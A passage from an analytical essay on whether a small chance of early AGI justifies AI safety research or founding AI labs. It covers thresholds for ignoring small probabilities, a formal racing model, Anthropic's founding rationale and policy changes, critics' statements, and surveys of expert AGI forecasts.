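| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row |

Monton doesn't think everyone has to use his number, only that it should be reasonable.

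A 0.1% chance of early AGI is ten times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability, about 145 times Condorcet's and two trillion times Monton's, so none of these thresholds would justify dismissing a chance of 0.1 to 1%.

The rule has a serious flaw, though, because its result depends on how you group the possibilities. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game in which a machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and, say, a million, and you get that many dollars. You'd be foolish not to play. But each number has about a one-in-a-million chance, so on Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold you should ignore every one of them.

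The same thing happens with dates. A 1% chance of AGI within ten years is about a 1 in 365,000 chance for any particular day, which is below both of the older thresholds. Someone who ignored the chance for each day would ignore the chance for the whole decade. Barrington argues in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that rules of this kind can't escape the problem.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix, though they don't endorse it. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into finer pieces doesn't change the ranking, so the grouping no longer matters. Kosonen points out that human extinction probably isn't at either extreme. There is a real chance that the future will be worse than extinction, because of enormous suffering, and a real chance that it will be much better. Extinction therefore isn't ignored,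 and even a one-in-a-billion cut in its probability counts.

This version still gives odd results near the threshold. It ranks one life with a probability just above the threshold over 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either back to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences.

### One researcher's chance

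One researcher's chance of changing the outcome can still fall below a threshold. Suppose AGI has a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and a particular researcher has a 1 in 10 million chance (an invented figure) of preventing a disaster if it does. The researcher's overall chance of preventing a disaster is then one in a billion, which is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but two million times Monton's.

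Kosonen works out a similar figure for someone who gives $10,000 to AI safety, using estimates from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill:

- AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within 100 years.
- Spending $1 billion would lower that chance by 1% of itself.
- The donor supplies 1/100,000 of the billion.

The donation therefore has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. By her figures, the same money spent on finding dangerous asteroids would have a 1 in 33 quadrillion chance, which is too small to count even by Monton's standard.

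To ignore the researcher's work, you have to apply the threshold to the difference the researcher makes. Either the disaster happens with or without their work, or it doesn't happen either way, or their work prevents it. The last case has a one-in-a-billion chance, so you treat it as impossible, and the research counts as worthless.

Kosonen rejects this version because following it can mean choosing a plan that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. In her example, humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and either of two space programs might extend that. She sets the threshold unrealistically high, just above 2%, to keep the numbers simple.

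| Event | Chance | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Program 1 does at least as well as Program 2 in every event and better in event B. But it has only a 2% chance of reaching 5 billion years, so the rule excludes events B and C and values the program at 1.03 billion years. Program 2 has a 4% chance of reaching 2 billion years, which is large enough to count, so the rule excludes only event C and values the program at 1.04 billion years. The rule therefore ranks Program 2 higher, even though it is the worse program.

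The rule also doesn't specify whether to count the chance of success for one person, a lab or the whole field. If 10,000 researchers each have a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a disaster, and the chances add up, the group's chance is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying by the 1% chance of early AGI gives 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold and below Buffon's. With 100,000 researchers, the group would reach Buffon's threshold as well. If each researcher ignores their own tiny chance, nobody does the research, and the group loses a chance that each of them might have thought worth taking.

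People often act on small chances of making a large difference. If a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the vote is worth $3,000 to the country in expectation, although it will almost certainly change nothing. If an engineer's improvement lowers a reactor's chance of melting down by one in a million each year, it has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of preventing a meltdown over 40 years, and few people would call the work a waste of time. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it's hard to find a view that rules out the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also ruling out voting, seatbelts and safer reactors. He adds that, given how controversial all these views are, it would be naive to put preventing extinction first when the odds are as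 low as one in a quadrillion.

The comparison has limits. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that the risk on any one drive is tiny, but people wear seatbelts because it adds up to about 1 in 100 over a lifetime of driving. It doesn't follow that they should make big sacrifices for a single one in a million chance. Engineers, too, look after many reactors for decades, so the small chances add up and their work prevents actual meltdowns. The chances may not add up in this way for AGI, because it may arrive only once.

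Monton makes a related argument, that we live once and briefly, so long shots may never have time to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed. That reply is good if the long shots are on different things, but weaker for a thousand researchers all preparing for AGI within ten years, because their bets all fail together if AGI doesn't come by then.

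The probabilities also differ in how well we can estimate them. Analysts can estimate the chance of a decisive vote from polls and past results, and engineers can test valves. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate a researcher's chance of preventing an AI disaster. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* separates known chances, like those in a lottery, from low probabilities that reflect our uncertainty about how the world works. Someone who counted the first kind in full and rounded the second down to zero could vote and still turn down the AI job. This distinction seems a better reason for treating the two choices differently than the size of the probabilities. But it still needs a threshold, and it would be strange to round a probability down to zero because we know so little about it.

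### If the danger never ends

Another way to resist the argument is to count small chances in full but question how much is at stake. Kosonen describes a challenge from the philosopher David Thorstad, based on a simple model of Toby Ord's. Suppose every century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

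v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, humanity will survive another four centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, would raise that to five. If the risk is 1% a century, doing the same raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is always one century, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century. People who think the world is very dangerous often conclude that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. In this model their pessimism doesn't strengthen their case, because the people they save are likely to die in a later disaster.

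The common reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous time. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the future is worth 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries rather than one. Ord thinks humanity's first task is to reach a state where the risk stays low, while Thorstad thinks risk probably doesn't follow this pattern. The arrival of AGI is one of the better candidates for a danger that people face only once. But something would have to keep the risk low for a very long time afterward, and nobody has shown that anything would.

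The argument about AGI can still hold if Thorstad is right. A century with 11 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, contains about 14 billion lives. If AI is the only danger, at 0.1% a century, Kosonen's $10,000 donor removes one ten-millionth of the century's risk and saves about 1,400 lives in expectation. The same money spent on malaria nets saves about 2.5. If the total risk from all causes is one in six, which is Ord's estimate, the donor removes a much smaller share of it and saves about eight. That is still about three times as many as the nets save, but the inputs could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three.

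For anyone who counts future people, Kosonen's figures imply that giving to AI safety does more good than giving to malaria nets if we expect at least 25 billion people to live after the next 100 years. That is far fewer than the 10³⁸ lives in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. If the population and the yearly risk of extinction stay constant, the expected number reaches 25 billion when humanity can expect to last about 265 years.

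### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley's budget calculation already left out future people, and Kosonen also notes that work against extinction might be worth its cost for its near-term benefits alone. Her donor has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, equivalent in expectation to saving 0.8 lives among today's 8 billion people. That comes to $12,500 per life, well below the amount the American standard for road safety would justify.

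With the stakes capped at 8 billion lives, a chance smaller than 1 in 8 billion is always worth less than saving one life for certain. The cap therefore rules out fanaticism and Pascal's mugging, which both rely on payoffs large enough to make up for any tiny probability. The researcher's one in a billion chance is worth eight lives, or 0.8 if the chance of early AGI is 0.1%.

Eight lives is a good result for a career, but malaria nets save a life for a little over $4,000, so the researcher could do as much by donating about $33,000 for nets. A government that already spends millions of dollars to save one citizen should pay for the research. A donor who would otherwise buy nets, and who counts only people alive today, should pay for it only if the chance of early AGI is above 1%, or if a researcher's chance of preventing a disaster is above the invented figure of 1 in 10 million.

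## Whether the argument supports building AGI or only preparing for it

The researchers and donors in these calculations were trying to make AGI safer, and none of them was building it. A small chance of early AGI gives them a reason to work, but it isn't yet a reason to start a company that trains the largest models it can afford. To get from "AGI may come soon" to "we should build it," the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic added three premises:

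- Somebody will build AGI anyway.
- A careful builder is better than a careless one.
- Safety researchers need leading models to study.

### "Somebody will build it anyway"

Altman started from this premise in his first email to Musk about a lab. OpenAI kept to it, writing in its 2023 statement on planning for AGI that it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever." Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable."

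The word "forever" makes OpenAI's claim easy to accept, since a permanent ban would have to hold in every country for as long as anybody can make computer chips. But a founder needs the stronger claim that AGI will arrive at about the same time whether or not the new lab exists. OpenAI didn't think the pace was fixed, since it suggested in the same statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models.

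The certainty that somebody will eventually build AGI is also a poor reason to hurry for someone who gives it only a 1% chance within ten years, unless an early lead lasts for decades.

Founders can also help make the premise true by acting on it. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because Google had bought DeepMind, and people who left OpenAI started Anthropic. Each group could say that the others would carry on without it, and each was probably right, but there would have been much less of a race if they had all stayed out. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He was criticizing an essay in which Amodei proposed slowing AI down, but the two agree more than they seem to on this point, since proposing a slowdown only makes sense if someone can change the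 pace.

### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they founded the company because they believed AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within the coming decade, and they weren't confident it would go well. Kaplan (2023), another co-founder, gave the Senate the same reason in nearly the same words in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*.

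Anthropic thought it more likely than not that rapid progress would continue until AI could do most knowledge work, so it wasn't relying on a small chance. Models had improved predictably as they grew, and they had overcome some of the obstacles that looked serious in 2019, such as logical reasoning. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room to spend more.

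Anthropic also addressed readers who thought this was wrong. It argued that the picture was "plausible enough that it cannot be confidently dismissed," and that with so much at stake, companies, governments and civil society should put serious effort into research and planning. This is the small-chance argument, and Anthropic used it only to call for preparation, a conclusion the argument supports well.

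Anthropic's case for building is that researchers need to study "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. It gave four reasons why smaller models would not be enough. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, nobody will be able to prove it without using them.

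Anthropic admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off, because safety-minded research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It said it generally didn't publish work that makes models more capable. It had also trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it to the public until the gap between Claude and other released models was smaller. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, and the case for a careful builder depends on this sort of restraint.

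How much good a careful builder does also depends on how hard the problem is. Anthropic considered three possibilities:

- If safety turns out to be easy, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does.
- If it is hard but soluble, Anthropic's research could make the difference.
- If it is practically impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and sound the alarm.

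The benefit of building therefore comes mostly from the middle case. In the worst case, the lab has helped bring forward something nobody should build, and its warning may not make up for that. Anthropic conceded that the worst case might look like the easy case until very powerful systems exist, so the warning could come late.

The first investors also had to accept some of this. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind a decade earlier, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. Both had donated to work on AI risk for years, which suggests that they weren't investing only for the return. But donors can fund safety research directly. Buying shares in a lab makes sense as a way to reduce risk only if the lab will be safer than whatever would have taken its place, or if the investors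 can influence it.

In *Anthropic*, a page of notes, Matuschak found the company's 2023 case unpersuasive because it hardly discussed incentives. He thought the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to speed up, and that any claim they would resist it needed much more defense. He also asked whether other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

### How close to the front

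The case that safety researchers need leading models has become stronger with time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying them to understand the dangers of later systems to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought the current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

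If he is right, people who began safety research in 2015 had little to study, and step 3 of the five-step argument, that work done now could improve the outcome, was weaker then than it seemed. So the premise that supports building a lab also undermines the case for preparing early. This conclusion is probably too strong, because some early work on small systems does carry over, as Amodei and Christiano's method of learning from human choices did, though it is hard to tell in advance which work will.

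Researchers can also study a leading model without owning the company that makes it. Amodei's plan for slowing down would begin by giving outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, the same sort of access as employees. No lab offered anything like that in 2021, so this argument is weaker against founding Anthropic that year than against founding another lab today.

Anthropic has also changed its view of how close to the front it has to be. In 2023 it wanted to avoid a world where the most safety-conscious researchers only worked with systems "far behind the frontier." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a recent comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place." That comment justifies trying to win the race, not just joining it to stay near the front. The need for models to study doesn't justify trying to win, because a researcher with the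 second-best model in the world has nearly as much to learn from.

### What another lab does to a race

The best-known early objection is *Should AI Be Open?*, the December 2015 post by Scott Alexander that Hassabis sent to Musk. Alexander imagined a Dr. Good, who has to work out how to control an AI before switching it on, and a Dr. Amoral, who skips that step, so that the most careless person in the world sets the pace. He allowed that sharing could be a good idea if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because sharing would prevent anyone from using a monopoly on AI to seize power.

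He was criticizing OpenAI's promise to publish. A lab that keeps its methods secret avoids that problem, but it can still speed up its rivals, who see what its products can do and ask their own investors for more money.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled this kind of worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

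Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the real situation in AI research at the time. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also raises its chance of winning and then causing a disaster by ε/n. No team wants to change its level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

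s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at full safety if that comes out above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When µ is 2 and the enmity between teams, e, is 1, two teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. With three teams the chance of disaster is 33%, and with five it is 60%. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team figure to 20%. If each of the three teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 50%. If they all know each other's capabilities too, it reaches 53%, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skip precautions.

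Adding a team usually makes the race more dangerous in this model, but the model treats all teams as alike, and a founder of a safety-minded lab will say that theirs is different. The table applies the same equations to a race with a third team that takes every precaution whatever the others do. It assumes that enmity is at its maximum and that no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

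| Teams in the race | Chance of disaster if µ = 1 | Chance of disaster if µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 50% | 0% |
| Two ordinary teams and a careful one | 50% | 18% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% | 33% |

A careful third team is much better than a careless one, but no better than having no third team, and a good deal worse if µ is 2. The careful team never causes a disaster itself, and it wins 23% of the time. But the other two teams now have one more rival to beat, so they lower their safety from 1 to about 0.77.

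The premise that a careful builder is better than a careless one does not by itself justify a new lab. It is a good reason for an existing lab to take more care, or for a careful person to take a job that a careless one would otherwise get. A founder who adds a lab to the race needs to show that it makes the others safer, or at least doesn't make them hurry.

Amodei claims that it does make them safer, and he calls this the "race to the top." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives hiring as an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The model leaves this out because its teams can't copy one another. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some safety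 methods have made AI products more useful and easier to sell.

The evidence from outside the company is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, ranks OpenAI first for assessing risks because it runs broader tests and works more with outside testers, as we would expect in a race to the top. But xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades, years after they had a careful example to follow. Companies also copy one another in loosening restrictions. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their AI.

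Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field." He believes the good effect has outweighed the acceleration, though nobody has measured either.

### What acceleration can cost

A new lab doesn't have to double the chance of early AGI, as in the earlier example, to cancel out its own safety work. Again with invented numbers, suppose that without the lab AGI has a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does. The lab's safety research lowers the chance of disaster to 9.5%, but its other work raises the chance of AGI within ten years to 1.2%. The total risk over the decade goes from

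0.01 × 0.10 = 0.100% to 0.012 × 0.095 = 0.114%.

If a lab raises the chance of AGI from 1% to 1.2% and lowers the chance that AGI would cause a disaster from 10% to 9.5%, the overall chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.114%. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, that increase amounts to 1.12 million more expected deaths. To break even, the lab would have to raise the chance of AGI to no more than about 1.05%, or lower the chance that AGI would cause a disaster to about 8.3%.

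This calculation covers only ten years, which understates the case for the lab if AGI is certain to come eventually. In that case, if the lab's improvement lasts, the total risk falls from 10% to 9.5%, and it no longer matters that the lab brought AGI forward. But if people who get AGI after the ten years will have learned enough to face only a 5% chance of disaster, with or without the lab, then the lab slightly raises the total risk, from 5.050% to 5.054%. Whether the lab reduces the risk depends on whether its research would still be useful decades later, and on how much people would have learned without it.

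The sum also leaves out any good that AGI might do. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If an AGI that went well halved that number for a decade, it would save 300 million lives, and the lab's extra chance of getting there would be worth about 560,000 lives in expectation. That makes up for half of the added deaths. (It also wouldn't be much comfort to someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.)

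The smaller the starting chance of early AGI, the more the argument favors preparing for it over building it, which is a problem for anyone who founds a lab because of a small chance. If the chance is 1%, the lab does no net harm only if it adds no more than 0.05 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points if the chance is 80%. A founder who believes that AGI is nearly certain to arrive soon can't make that much likelier, so a modest improvement in safety is enough to justify the lab, but a founder who thinks early AGI is very unlikely could do far more harm by raising the chance.

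### Who bears the cost

Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, objects to building AGI because of the harm it does today. She told Scientific American, in the interview *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that nobody should use "a tiny possibility on the far-off horizon" to justify extraordinary and irreversible damage in the present. Altman wants OpenAI to have 250 gigawatts of data centers by 2033, about 45 times what New York City uses on average. Hao expects fossil fuels to supply most of it, and says power companies are already keeping coal and gas plants open longer. In Kenya she met workers who suffered psychological trauma from reading some of the worst material on the internet so that OpenAI could build a filter.

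She means the possibility that AGI comes and everything turns out fine. She is criticizing people who use a small chance of a wonderful future to defend present harm, not people who want to guard against a small chance of disaster. She also thinks the possibility has no scientific support, and cites a survey in which roughly 75% of long-standing AI researchers outside industry didn't think the field was on the path to AGI. The survey is a reason to lower the probability of early AGI, but a quarter of the researchers didn't express that doubt, and those who did could still give early AGI a chance well above 1%.

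Her point about who bears the harm is harder to answer. A homeowner who insures against fire pays the premium, while the workers in Kenya and the people living near the power plants are harmed by a bet that somebody else chose. An expected value calculation adds up all the gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so the total can favor the bet despite these harms if the possible gain is large enough. Safety research on a modest budget hardly raises the problem. The objection applies mainly to building AGI, and it gets stronger as training runs get bigger.

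The labs have answered in general terms. In 2023 OpenAI said it did not want to stop because the possible benefits were so large, and that releasing weaker systems first gives people time to adapt while the stakes are low. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." These are reasons for somebody to build AI, but they don't explain why contractors should do traumatic work for it, and a lab could pay and treat those contractors much better without giving up its plans.

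Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's safety work. She says the company has always concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current models, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that some of today's faults, including bias and dishonesty, may be early examples of the problems that more powerful systems will have. If so, researchers have less need to choose between present and future harm than Khlaaf suggests.

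### The promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly committed to developing models beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards. The commitment answered part of the objection about racing, because it at least distinguished Anthropic from any lab that would continue even if it couldn't make its models safe.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued, in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe." On his reading, Anthropic now commits to holding back only while it leads, and will otherwise keep pace with competitors even if a release would be unsafe.

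The new policy's reasoning applies the "built anyway" premise to the pause itself. Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The problem is that every lab can use the same reasoning. If each says it would stop if the others did, none of them stops. A careful lab does good by behaving differently from the others, and the new policy allows it to give that up when the pressure is greatest.

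The race model gives Anthropic some support, because a cautious team loses more often. With µ at 2, a team that takes every precaution wins 23% of the time, compared with 33% if it behaves like its two rivals. But the chance of disaster is 18% when the team keeps its promise to take every precaution, instead of 33%, partly because its rivals feel less pressure to cut corners. Anthropic's reason therefore holds only if it does something valuable at the frontier that the model leaves out, such as raising standards across the industry or using its best models to defend against carelessly built ones.

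Amodei defended the change in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed it among the company's failings. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei said Anthropic needed the flexibility. He agreed that it could have handled the comment about second place better. Calvin's list also included deals for $500 billion worth of computing and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, which Amodei called ordinary business. In reply, Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, including delaying a model called Mythos, supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, though he thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

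### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, yet "races to build it first." They also say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that suits it. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company."

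*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they also include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. People with such different views can't all think that building AGI is wrong, but they share a distrust of a company that, in the words of the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good."

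That is a fair warning about the argument as well as the company. Any founder can claim the premise that a careful builder is better than a careless one. Musk and Altman used it against Google, and Anthropic's founders used it after leaving OpenAI. The premise becomes more dangerous as the stakes grow, because someone sure of being the careful builder can justify almost any amount of speed or power. Brockman and Sutskever had seen the same danger in Musk in 2017.

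Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he now wants laws that would limit the speed of progress and prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work will make AI turn out well. This matters because if careful work can't solve the problem, Anthropic is in the worst of its own three cases.

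Soares, writing as So8res (2026), makes a narrower criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* than in the statement he signed. He says he isn't confident what someone should do if they can't stop the race but could run it more safely. He is confident that anyone who takes on building superintelligence must do everything in their power to "*change the circumstances*." On this view, a lab can use the excuse that "somebody will build it anyway" only as long as it is trying to make that false.

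Amodei can point to his proposals for laws and for coordination with China, and his critics to the stock offering, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders now holds shares worth more than $20 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to push back. Matuschak had wanted Anthropic to discuss these incentives.

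On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control, whatever the business or political pressure. If he means it, the promise is stronger than the policy Anthropic adopted in February. The promise will be hardest to keep when a rival is about to overtake Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reads the February policy as allowing the company to go ahead in that situation.

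## How the probabilities look in December 2026

In 2011 Shane Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018. In February 2016 Elon Musk thought the chance of DeepMind alone building a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Neither happened, which is the result to expect nine times out of ten from a 10% chance. Both men had reasons to sound urgent, since Legg was building DeepMind and Musk was competing with it. But AI researchers surveyed in the same decade gave early AGI similar odds.

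### What researchers expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that people who choose to specialize in AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do.

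Walsh also describes a survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni that seems to show the opposite. Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, none chose "in the next 10 years," 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. But each fellow could pick only one of four answers, and surveys like this can't measure small probabilities. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 60% chance of taking more than 25 would have picked the same answer as one who gave the early date no chance.

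Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) did ask for probabilities in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. The average forecast was a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

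The respondents behind that average disagreed a lot. The average would have been the same if a tenth of them had been certain of success by 2025 and the rest certain of failure. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, and those from North America put it 74 years away.

The wording of the question mattered even more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about jobs instead of tasks, and they gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the answers should be close, but the 50% dates for tasks and jobs were 77 years apart. Answers also differed depending on whether the question gave a probability and asked for the year or gave a year and asked for the probability. The respondents knew a great deal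 about machine learning but evidently had no settled view about AGI.

This is less of a problem for the small-chance argument than for anyone who wants a single date, because the answers about occupations imply a chance of about 5% over ten years and those about tasks a little over 10%, both well above 1%.

The dates then hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that put the 50% date at 2060. AI Impacts, which had helped run the 2016 survey, repeated it in 2022 with 738 researchers and also got 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out over the following months, and when AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the 50% date had moved to 2047. The table compares these forecasts with those of Legg and Holden Karnofsky.

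| Who and when | What they were forecasting | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | 2018 | 2028 |
| Mixed group of experts, 2012–13 | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Every task | 2025 | 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Every occupation | 2036 | 2138 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | Before 2036 | About 2060 |
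| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Legg was early by anyone's standards, but Karnofsky was not, since the researchers of 2016 had given 10% by 2025 for something harder.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the question of whether the jump to 2047 came from evidence or from an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Researchers didn't always have this habit, since in 2016 they placed AGI 45 years away. But the 2047 estimate, made in 2023, was 24 years away. In 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI by 2050 if it comes this century, which was also 24 years away. The two groups answered different questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

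AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They expected automating their own job to take much longer. The median estimate was 80 years among respondents from Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America, which puts it between 2096 and 2140. Serious forecasters now discuss 2027 as a possible date.

### Ten conditions and 0.4%

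One careful estimate does fall between 0.1 and 1%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4%. It was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges gave figures from about 10% to 45%. Sanders knew the field as a research engineer at OpenAI, and he had won prizes in forecasting tournaments.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and that companies already use on a large scale. The paper lists ten things that would have to go right by 2043 and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had gone right.

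| Condition | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| A huge increase in chips and electric power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
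| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions tends to produce a small number. Ten conditions with a 90% chance each give 35%, and ten with an 80% chance each give 11%. This calculation is correct if the conditions are independent, but conditions like these are often met or missed together.

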